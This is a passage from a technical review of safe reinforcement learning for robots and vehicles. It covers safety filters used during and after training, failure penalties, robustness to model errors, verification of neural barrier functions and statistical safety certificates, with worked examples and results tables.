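With more training, CPO caught up with the others on Goal and with all but the rollout-based filter on Circle. The rollout-based filter also made learning faster on Circle, where chasing reward drives the car toward the wall. On Goal, the car can often take a short route that avoids every obstacle, and the filter made little difference to learning speed.

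The results agree with the theorem but are not a strict test of it, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based filter tests only one fallback, so it can block viable actions. Filtering cannot raise the best achievable return, so the rollout-based filter's advantage on Circle must come from making learning easier.

The violation counts also exclude failures from an earlier phase, in which Oh and colleagues trained the fallback and the safety value for 2 million steps, 20 times the step limit on Goal. The comparison of learning speeds leaves out those steps too. Like other safety critics of this kind, theirs had to learn from failures. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. None of this does any harm in a simulator, and one filter can serve many tasks. But the zero in the table does not mean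 that a real car could have learned everything without a crash.

### Training with the filter or adding it later

An engineer could also train the agent in simulation without the filter and add the filter only at deployment. The agent then faces corrections it never encountered in training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the resulting loss of performance on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly outside the permitted area, so perfect tracking was unsafe. The highest possible return was 250.

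They compared training without a filter to a combination of three changes. A predictive safety filter corrected the actions during training, every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan, and the agent paid a penalty for each correction:

r − w‖a_proposed − a_executed‖².

The table gives averages over five training runs. "Jerkiness" measures how fast the motor commands changed during filtered flights.

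| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter raised the filtered return by at most 7%, about one standard deviation of the results. It reduced jerkiness more clearly, because the agent learned to avoid actions that the filter would correct. A few violations remained because the filter used soft constraints.

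The penalty also solves the aliasing problem. If the car proposes coasting and the filter brakes at 3.6 m/s², the penalty is 3.6²w, or about 13w, and it shrinks as the agent proposes more braking. In principle, the penalty does not change the best achievable return, because the agent can always propose the action that the filter would have executed and get the same reward with no penalty. But too large a weight makes the agent overcautious in practice, and at w = 100 most of the gain in return was gone.

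On the real drone, training with the filter and a penalty with w = 1 raised the filtered return from 264 to 316 out of 375. An agent trained without the filter but penalised for violations reached 312, so most of the gain came from having some safety signal during training, and the filter itself added little.

Filtered training needed fewer steps but more computation per step. In the simulation, the standard agent needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as agents trained with the filter and safe starts. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long. The saving in steps is worth the extra computation on a robot, where steps are slow and risky, but not in a fast simulator.

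### Dependence on the filter

The table also shows how strongly an agent can come to rely on its filter. With w = 1, the return fell from 214 to 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. The optimality theorem does not rule out such reliance. A car that always requests full throttle and leaves the braking to the filter gets the same return in the filtered process as a car that makes the same corrections itself. With w = 10, the average return did not collapse without the filter, but it varied much more between runs, and the drone still violated its constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter.

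Some engineers want to remove the safety filter after training, because it takes computing time and needs information that the robot may not have. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train the policy with a barrier-function filter and add a reward for proposing actions that satisfy the barrier inequality. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot, for which a formula gives the corrected action without a solver. They prove that this formula, though derived for continuous time, keeps the robot's motion safe in simulation up to an error that vanishes as the time step shrinks. The proof covers only filtered motion, so the evidence for the unfiltered policy comes from experiments, including one in which a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs.

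The approach works less well in crowded spaces. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) rebuilt it with a different learning algorithm for simulated robots that must cross each other's paths. Without the filter, collisions occurred in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, and in 3% to 67% with three. With three robots and four obstacles, the robots also reached almost none of their goals, even with the filter on. The added safety reward, rather than the filter, limited them here, because it discouraged them from approaching anything and every route passed close to something.

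### Learning through the filter

A differentiable filter lets the learner calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one, so it can include the correction matrix M automatically. Markgraf and colleagues prove that treating the filter as part of the policy in this way gives the same best achievable return as treating it as part of the environment. For the family of algorithms that sample actions at random and estimate only the value of states, the individual updates are also identical.

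When the policy proposed a single action per state, the differentiable version did worse on three of four simulated tasks, and several runs failed to converge. The derivative of the projection is exactly zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A critic that learns the filter's effect from data is only approximately flat in that direction, and its small errors can leave a slope the policy can learn from. After Markgraf and colleagues added a penalty on corrections to both versions, the differentiable one matched or beat the other on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

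Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, avoid most of this cost with a filter that has only one linear constraint, aᵀu ≥ c. If the proposed action u₀ violates it, the filter executes

u = u₀ + (c − aᵀu₀) a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

The vector a is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest. σ measures the disagreement among five safety critics that predict whether the robot will fall soon, and the constant λ determines how much this disagreement weakens the correction. An additional loss term, the "anticipation loss", trains the policy to propose actions closer to the filtered ones.

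In simulation, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with this filter withstood pushes and noisy actions better than one with no filter or with a learned barrier function. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the anticipation loss, because the safety critics also differed. A larger σ also makes the correction smaller, which is a doubtful design choice because the filter then intervenes least where its critics' estimates differ most.

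### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons why an agent trained behind a filter fails without it. First, the critic overvalues unsafe proposals because the filter corrected them before they did any harm. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of escaping one.

The method addresses each problem. It uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that evaluates only actions that appear in the data, and trains it on the executed actions instead of the proposed ones. It also generates artificial near-collision states, computes the filter's action in each, and trains the policy to imitate it. This second step, the distillation, requires no further driving, so it causes no collisions.

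The table shows how policies trained with three robots performed without a filter. The robots controlled their acceleration and sensed only what was within 3 metres.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with filter | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL with filter | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |
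| SAC with filter and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL with filter and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |

Most of the safety comes from distillation. Reinforcement learning mainly helped the robots reach their goals in larger groups. With 16 robots, the full method reached 99.6% of goals, compared with 92.6% for distillation alone. With three robots, the full method reached fewer goals than SAC, but the filter itself reached only about 95% in these scenes.

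Across all settings with one or three robots and local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes. If the episodes are representative, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600, at 95% confidence. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting, because they cut through narrow gaps where the policies with local sensing waited.

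Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots that control their velocity directly. If the unfiltered policy misses the barrier inequality ḣ ≥ −αh by at most ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 m/s, a robot can intrude at most 5 centimetres into its safety margin. To turn this bound into a probability of collision, one must also assume that the artificial states cover those the robots visit. For robots that control their acceleration, the error from discrete time steps can take up most of the margin, so the evidence for them comes from tests. In 17 of 18 unfiltered flights with three or five real Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

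The gain from removing the filter grows with the size of the group. A joint filter for 20 robots needs every robot's state and proposed action, and takes 16.9 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step. The distilled policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

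## Can a penalty for failure replace the filter?

Instead of using a filter, many engineers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent fails, usually end the episode there, and rely on training to produce a policy that avoids failure. In principle, if failure always follows within a bounded time after the agent leaves the viability kernel, any penalty above a finite threshold makes the best policy both safe and optimal for its task. But the agent learns from the penalty only by failing, so the penalty cannot protect it during training as a filter can.

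Designers usually set the penalty by hand, and its size varies widely. Among recent humanoid controllers, *CLOT* (2026) gives early termination a weight of −200, while *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses −10. Some penalties are too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much risk published reward functions for self-driving cars allow. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would be acceptable.

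### Why a finite penalty is enough

Suppose that the agent receives a penalty p when it fails, and the episode then ends. Let V(s) be the highest return the agent can achieve from a viable state s without failing, and let V_p(s) be the highest return when it may fail and receive the penalty. Massiani and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that, from any doomed state, the agent fails within T_f steps whatever it does. Their argument has four steps.

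1. Inside the kernel, a policy that never fails never pays the penalty. Its return is the same for every p, so the agent can always secure V(s).
2. Outside the kernel, every policy fails within T_f steps, so the penalty lowers its return by at least γ^(T_f)·p. If rewards there are at most R ≥ 0, then V_p(s) ≤ R(1 + γ + … + γ^(T_f)) − γ^(T_f)·p, which falls without limit as p grows.
3. For a large enough p, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than staying, even if the action that leaves earns the highest possible reward and the action that stays earns the lowest: r_out + γ max V_p(outside) < r_in + γ min V(inside).
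4. The best policy then never leaves the kernel or pays the penalty, so it simply maximises the original reward among safe policies. Raising p further changes nothing.

Massiani and colleagues call the resulting V_p a safe value function. A perfect filter allows the same best return by blocking the actions that leave the kernel, whereas the penalty makes those actions suboptimal.

The bound on the time to failure is realistic for many machines. If a car with a top speed of 15 m/s can no longer avoid a wall, it hits the wall within three seconds, because full braking would otherwise have stopped it by then. But in a common simplified model of walking, a robot just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily many steps before it falls. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a flaw of the model, since real robots and people do not take arbitrarily long to fall.

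### How large the penalty has to be

Solving the inequality in step 3 for p gives the threshold:

p\* = [ R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

V_min is the lowest value of V in the kernel. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with V_min = 0, T_f = 10 steps and γ = 0.99, the bracketed term is 10.47 + 1.01 = 11.48. Dividing it by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 gives 12.7. The table compares three discount factors and includes the car example, where three seconds is 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

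| γ | Weight of a penalty 10 steps away | Threshold for T_f = 10 | Threshold for T_f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 12.7 | 37.6 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 22.9 | 253 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4,095 | 4.3 billion |

An agent with γ = 0.5 discounts a penalty ten steps away to about a thousandth of its size, while immediate rewards count in full. The penalty must be large enough to make up for this, so the threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure.

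The formula combines worst cases from different states, so a smaller penalty is often enough. The formula is exact for a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds from the ledge. If the robot drives off the ledge, it gains 1 point per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. Let τ be the time after which a reward counts for 37% of its full value. The penalty threshold is 59 for τ = 0.2 seconds and 4.4 for τ = 1 second. It rises to 5.4 for τ = 10 seconds because the later points lost on the shelf count for more.

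Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest event in a chain of failures. If the designer ends the episode at the ledge and applies the penalty there, the threshold for τ = 0.2 drops from 59 to 0.2.

The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a second example, a simulated satellite has to stay between two distances from a planet, with γ = 0.6. If it earns a reward only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near that height, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite also earns the reward while passing too fast to stop. If the reward function instead subtracts reward for high speed and thrust, the penalty has to be 136, because some safe paths now lose a lot of reward.

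With no task reward, the value function V_p is zero in the kernel and negative outside it, so engineers could use it to identify the kernel and build a filter. For the satellite with a penalty of 1, however, the gap between values inside and outside the kernel is only about 0.005.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach a very similar threshold. Their agent pays a cost C at every step after it has failed, and C must exceed

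(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where H is the longest time to failure. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and the same rewards as before, this is about 0.106 per step, or 10.6 in total.

### When some risk is allowed

The result does not carry over to a constrained Markov decision process with a non-zero budget for failure. Massiani and colleagues show this with two states, one viable and one failed. In the viable state, a safe action earns 0 and keeps the agent there. A risky action earns 1 and leads to failure at the next step. With γ = 0.1, that failure adds 0.1 to the discounted risk. If the limit on this risk is 0.01, the agent may take the risky action with a probability of at most 10%, and the best policy takes it with exactly that probability. (This counts a single choice. If the agent chooses again at every step, the limit is about 9%, and the argument is the same.)

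With a penalty, the risky action is worth 1 − 0.1p.

- If p is below 10, the best policy always takes it.
- If p is above 10, the best policy never takes it.
- If p is exactly 10, both actions are worth 0, so every policy is equally good, including one that always fails.

No penalty makes the 10% policy the only best policy. The best policy under a risk budget may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another problem that no weighted sum of rewards can solve. Its method adds the penalty weights to the state and keeps updating them while the policy runs, so the agent's behaviour changes as the weights change.

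Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, meant to rule out every action whose lowest achievable failure probability is δ or more. Their penalty formula is valid only if qγ^H is greater than δ, where q is a lower bound on the probability that such an action leads to failure within H steps. But they note that q cannot exceed δ, so the condition never holds and the derivation yields no usable penalty.

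A penalty can still push the risk as low as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks that end either in a goal or in an unsafe state. They prove that the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending if the penalty is larger than

(R_max − R_min) · D/C

and also larger than the worst ordinary reward in size. D is the longest expected duration of an episode, and C measures, from 0 to 1, how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. With rewards between −1 and 0 and D = 20, the penalty has to exceed 20 if C is 1, and 200 if C is 0.1. The less control the agent has, the larger the penalty must be.

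### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A penalty for failure gives the agent no reason to keep a margin. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that driving rewards of this kind give a near-collision the same value as safer driving. The best policy may therefore keep the agent at the edge of the kernel, where a small disturbance is enough to cause a failure.

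*Viability of Future Actions* proposes a remedy that uses the entropy term already present in soft actor-critic and similar algorithms. These algorithms maximise the return plus α times the discounted entropy of the policy, where α is the temperature. Entropy measures how random the choice of action is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses evenly among n actions. A safe policy can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in a state with four viable actions and zero in a state with one. The agent therefore gives up some reward to avoid states with few viable actions, which are also the states where the learnable safety measure is low.

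However, no finite penalty is exact any more. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value including future entropy, so even a fatal action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the agent chooses between a viable action and a fatal one, and the viable action's value is higher by 10. At α = 1, the agent takes the fatal action with a probability of 0.0045%, so its probability of failing within 1,000 such choices is 4.4%. At α = 2, the probability is 0.67% per choice, and failure within 1,000 choices is almost certain.

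The paper proves that a large enough penalty pushes the probability of every non-viable action in a viable state below any chosen level, and brings the policy as close as desired to the best safe one. The required penalty grows with the temperature. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each viable state is viable. An engineer can therefore train a stochastic policy and deploy a version that always takes the most likely action.

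The first experiment uses a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and a target along the right-hand side. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step outside the cliff and the target. When every move into the cliff is blocked, higher temperatures shift the most likely path away from the cliff, and the agent takes longer to reach the target. If the agent maximizes only entropy and starts on the left, it heads for the top-left corner instead of the target.

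Without the fence, the policy becomes safer as the penalty rises and less safe as the temperature rises. An agent that falls into the cliff stays there but keeps receiving an entropy bonus, which totals about 28α at a discount factor of 0.95. It would receive the same bonus at the target, so only the penalty makes the cliff worse than the target.

The other experiments use soft actor-critic on two simulated machines. A pendulum earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle its motor cannot hold, and fails at 90 degrees. A one-legged hopper has to move forward without falling. The agents trained without noise, and the tests added random noise to the most likely action. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs. "Full noise" can shift a command by up to the motor's maximum.

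| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, half noise | Pendulum, full noise | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, half noise | Hopper, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Higher temperatures made both machines much more robust to noise but lowered their reward. The pendulum stayed closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. In some high-temperature runs the hopper learned to stand still, which is safe but does not accomplish the task. The link between entropy and robustness to noise rests on these experiments, because the theorems cover only safety without added noise.

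### Before the policy is optimal

At a temperature of 1.0, the hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without noise. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe only the best policy under a large enough penalty. Either the penalty was too small or training had not found the best policy. *Viability of Future Actions* attributes the large differences between runs to suboptimal solutions. An engineer who has only the trained network cannot tell from the theorems whether it is safe.

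Neural networks also undermine step 1 of the argument. In a table of values, the penalty affects only doomed states, but a network uses the same weights for states on both sides of the boundary. A large penalty can therefore distort its estimates inside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when values are estimated by a network.

A penalty can be too large in practice, although in theory it cannot. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights make the gradient noisier and can make the policy overcautious. In a grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. Their algorithm therefore estimates the penalty from the agent's value estimates as it learns. In a simulated navigation task, the algorithm had far fewer collisions than two methods that limit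 expected cost, but a lower return.

Even a well-chosen penalty allows failures while the agent learns. Thomas and colleagues reduce these failures by having the agent also practise in a learned model, where it can fail without harm. Their algorithm looks ten steps ahead and sets the penalty C from the rewards observed so far. On four simulated robots, it had a fraction of the violations that methods without a model had, with similar or better returns. But it starts by collecting data with random actions, and the robots still failed during training.

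A penalty can also help design a filter. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a modified reward to learn when a system should switch from an untrusted controller to its backup. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for the switching rule that interferes least while keeping the system safe, but the proof again covers only an optimal rule.

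## What is still guaranteed when the model or the learned set is wrong?

Suppose engineers have computed the braking car's viability kernel for brakes that slow it at 5 m/s², but on a wet road the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At 20 metres from the wall, the filter accepts any speed up to 14.1 m/s, but the car can now stop in time only from about 12.6 m/s or less. Between those speeds, the filter classifies the car as safe although it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. At 13 m/s, for example, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 16.9 metres, but the real distance is 21.1 metres, so the car hits the wall at 3 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. At 14 m/s, it hits the wall at 6 m/s.

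A least-restrictive filter also lets the task policy drive the car into this range. If the policy keeps requesting acceleration, the car speeds up until it reaches the edge of the assumed kernel, where the error matters. In the earlier run, which started 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the filter allowed four accelerations, after which the car was moving at 12 m/s with 15.6 metres left. With the weaker brakes it would need 18 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 4.4 m/s.

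Engineers can fix this by using the robust kernel, computed for the weakest brakes they expect. Designing for 4 m/s² lowers the speed limit at 20 metres to 12.6 m/s. On a dry road, that is 1.5 m/s, or about 11%, below the speed that would have been safe. The permitted speed grows with the square root of the assumed deceleration, so designing for 4.5 m/s² lowers it by only 5%, while designing for 2 m/s² lowers it by 37%. The guarantee holds only if the brakes are at least as strong as assumed. With brakes of 3.9 m/s², a car at the limit for 4 m/s² would hit the wall at 2 m/s.

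### Which errors break which guarantee

The proof for safety filters requires the fallback to work after every accepted action, for any disturbance within the bounds W. Several errors can violate this requirement, including brakes that are weaker than modeled.

| Error | Example | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances outside W | The brakes deliver 4 m/s², but the design assumed 5 | An accepted action can lead to a state from which the fallback fails |
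| A learned boundary that is wrong in places | With brakes of 5 m/s², a network accepts 14.3 m/s at 20 metres | The accepted set is not a safe set, even though the model is exact |
| Failure between time steps | The car clips a thin post between two checks | Safety holds at each check but not in between |
| A hazard missing from the failure set | The failure set contains the wall but no cyclists | The car still avoids the wall, but the filter does not protect cyclists |
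| Conditions outside the operating domain | The car aquaplanes, and its equations of motion no longer apply | The whole proof lapses, because any of its assumptions may be false |

The operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system must work safely. It includes W and other conditions, such as the terrain, the weather and the permitted starting states.

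Hsu and colleagues caution that a discrete-time proof needs an additional argument to cover the time between steps. Enlarging the obstacles in the model can provide one. If a filter checks a drone's position every tenth of a second and the drone flies at no more than 10 m/s, the drone travels at most one metre between checks, so it is always within half a metre of a checked position. If every obstacle in the model is half a metre larger on all sides than the real one, a path that passes every check is free of collisions.

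A missing hazard is harder to deal with, because the proof stays valid for the failure set as specified. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. One filter required the robot to reach the far side and to avoid failure only until then. In simulation, with pushes of up to 30 newtons, the robot often got across but could still fall while landing or regaining its balance. Another filter required it only to avoid failure, and the robot rarely completed the jump. A third filter, which also required the robot to stay safe after landing, had a significantly higher success rate than either.

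Engineers need a separate plan for conditions outside the operating domain. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, describe standards that require an automated vehicle to detect when it is approaching or leaving its domain and to start a controlled fallback, typically a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The fallback helps only if the vehicle notices the change while it still has a manoeuvre that works. If the car is 20 metres from the wall at 12.6 m/s when it detects ice, it can no longer stop. Hess and colleagues add that on public roads, engineers cannot specify every situation in advance and conditions can drift away from the system's training data.

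### Proving a neural barrier function correct

A network trained on sampled states may be wrong at the states in between, but for small systems a computer can check the whole state space. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network h is a valid barrier function. To be valid, h must be negative in every failure state and satisfy the barrier inequality ḣ ≥ −αh, with a positive constant α, wherever h is non-negative.

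The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex, it computes linear upper and lower bounds for the network, its slope and the system's equations. It then uses these to bound q, the value of ḣ + αh under the best available action.

- If the lower bound on q is non-negative at every corner, it is non-negative throughout the simplex, because a linear function takes its smallest value at a corner. The inequality therefore holds there.
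- If the upper bound on q is negative at a state where h is non-negative, the program has found a counterexample, and h is not a valid barrier function.
- If the bounds are too loose to decide, say −0.3 and 0.2, the program cuts the simplex in half along its longest edge. The bounds are usually tighter on the smaller pieces, so it tries again.

Vertovec and colleagues verified networks for six systems with two to four state variables. The largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, and verifying it took 145 seconds on a desktop computer. They also ran dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear conditions. It took 635 seconds on a network that their method verified in 1.7 seconds, and it timed out on the largest one.

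Larger networks are therefore less of an obstacle than before, but the number of state variables is still a major one. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and required checking more than three million simplices, although its network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. At a fixed resolution, the number of simplices grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is still far from being able to verify a walking robot with 36 of them.

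The proof also checks the network only against a set of equations, which in this case include no disturbance. A network that passes the test for braking at 5 m/s² is still wrong on a road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s².

### What a statistical certificate refers to

For larger systems, engineers can test a random sample of states and calculate how much of the learned set could still be unsafe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N states at random from the learned set and simulate the learned fallback policy from each. If k of the simulations end in failure, they choose ε so that

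Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a share ε of the set were unsafe. If the condition holds, the unsafe share is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. If no simulation fails, the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires about 37,000 simulations for ε = 0.1% and about 3.7 million for ε = 0.001%.

Lin and Bansal applied this to a nine-variable simulation of three cars that drive at constant speed and must steer to avoid one another. Their earlier method could certify only a set in which no sampled state failed, so a few errors by the network could force them to discard much of the set. Allowing some failures raised the certified volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81. It also lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, which makes the bound on the unsafe share 26 times as large. They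 also prove that split conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to calibrate a model's errors, amounts to the same method.

If another state is drawn from the set in the same way as the sample, ε is the chance that it is unsafe. ε is not the chance of a crash per hour or per journey, because a robot in use does not visit states at random. β is the chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the bound on ε is wrong.

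Suppose a learned set allows the car 14.2 m/s at 20 metres, slightly above the true limit of 14.14. If engineers sample speeds evenly from zero to 14.2, only 0.4% of them are unsafe. But a task policy that always requests more speed may bring the car to that distance at 14.2 m/s on every run, in which case the car crashes every time.

The certificate also inherits the simulator's errors and covers only a finite time horizon. It is still useful for comparing learned sets or rejecting a bad one, because it applies to any network and any fallback that a computer can simulate.

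### Testing a learned fallback against an opponent

A filter can also check a learned fallback as the robot moves, from the states it visits. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) simulates the task policy's proposed action followed by up to three seconds of the fallback. A second network, trained to make the robot fall, pushes the simulated robot with up to 50 newtons. The filter accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a low, stable stance without falling.

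In such a simulation, the fallback acts as it would on the robot, and a physics engine calculates the motion. If the simulator is accurate, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the learned opponent chooses the worst pushes. A simulated fall then proves that some permitted sequence of pushes defeats this fallback, so the override is not a false alarm. If the robot stays upright, the evidence is much weaker, because a better opponent might have made it fall.

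Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. They pulled the robot with a rope on flat ground, then had it cross a slope and foam mounds that were not in the training conditions. The critic filter in the table uses the learned safety value without simulating anything.

| Test on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
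|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 newtons withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Uneven-ground runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to cross uneven ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

With the gameplay filter running, the weakest tug that made the S40 fall peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the design limit. The comparison is rough because nobody can pull a rope exactly the same way twice. The filter also more than doubled the time the robot needed to cross the uneven ground.

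On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, and the manufacturer's own walking controller did so in 7 of 10. Both prevented falls in all five runs where the tugs stayed within 50 newtons. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer the filter to a good conventional controller.

In a harder simulated test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new opponent specifically to defeat the finished filter, using only pushes within the permitted range. This exposed the filter's main weakness, and the robot stayed safe in only 3% of 1,000 games. Some falls may have been unavoidable because the robot started in a state from which no policy could keep it safe. But Nguyen and colleagues have no proof that the filter's built-in opponent finds the worst pushes, and they advise against relying on the filter alone where failure is unacceptable.

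Requiring the robot to reach a stable stance also helps keep it safe when the simulation is short. When Nguyen and colleagues shortened the simulation to ten steps, the filter intervened more often, but the robot stayed safe in every run of that test. A version that only required the robot not to fall during the simulation did worse at short horizons than the unfiltered task policy, because it accepted actions that led to a fall just after the simulation ended.

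*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac) uses forward-reachable sets to apply the stricter check to a learned fallback. This covers every disturbance within the bounds instead of relying on one learned opponent, but in the paper's experiments it overrode the task policy about five times as often as a least-restrictive filter did.

Hardware tests can also show which of two learned fallbacks is better without establishing a bound for either. *MAGICS* reports a test in which a person pulled a Go2 robot from different angles with varying force. The MAGICS fallback was more robust than one trained with the ISAACS method.

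### Updating the safe set during operation

Engineers can let the car measure its brakes and enlarge the safe set as evidence comes in, rather than plan for the weakest brakes forever. The first safe set must still assume the weakest plausible brakes, as in the earlier test drives that began at 8.9 m/s, because the car may otherwise discover that its brakes are weak too late to stop. If it assumes 5 m/s² and brakes fully from 13 m/s at 20 metres, its calculated margin should stay constant, but with brakes of 4 m/s² the margin starts to shrink by 2.6 metres per second. The car could detect this within a fraction of a second, but it would already be unable to stop in time.

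Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, update safe sets in this way for robots whose masses, inertias or centres of mass are uncertain. Before deployment, they train one safety policy that takes both the state and these parameters as inputs, so that it does not need retraining when the estimates change. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. It simulates the safety policy from its current state for several parameter values that are still plausible.
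2. If the resulting safety value is at least a small threshold, the robot takes whatever action the task policy proposes.
3. If the value is lower, it uses the safety policy with the best current estimate of the parameters.
4. It compares the actual motion with its predictions and updates the range of plausible values.

Shih and colleagues tested this only in simulation, on a quadrotor with eight state variables and a three-jointed arm with six. Both avoided obstacles more reliably than they did with a safe set computed for fixed, nominal parameters, even when the simulation included noise that the model omitted. The arm benefited most in difficult scenarios.

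This method can correct a wrong parameter value, but it may miss an effect that the model has no parameter for. Past data can also become misleading. If the car measures its brakes on a dry road and then reaches a wet one, the updated set is too large, as the original was. A filter can reduce this risk by making the system retreat as soon as new measurements approach the edge of the current bounds, as the quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues did when it met an unfamiliar fan. The system also needs enough space to retreat.

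### Freezing robots and rare events

The more disturbances engineers include in W, the less the robot may do. If a self-driving car must allow for any nearby driver swerving into it at any moment, almost no gap in traffic is safe to enter. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem. Critics of worst-case methods therefore prefer to limit the probability of failure, so that an extremely unlikely event doesn't stop the robot from working.

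Nguyen and colleagues reply that "worst case" means the worst case within a set W that the designer has chosen. Engineers certify a lift for all loads up to its limit, and nobody would accept one that is safe for only 95% of them. If a robot is too cautious, they argue, its designers should exclude from W the events it isn't meant to guard against. This is mathematically correct, but excluding a swerve from W doesn't stop other drivers from swerving. The designers accept that risk and still need a way to judge how large it is.

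Removing events from W also doesn't help if the caution comes from a learned network. Ju and colleagues found that a safety critic that looks further ahead is better at predicting delayed falls, but is harder to train and can become overcautious in unfamiliar conditions.

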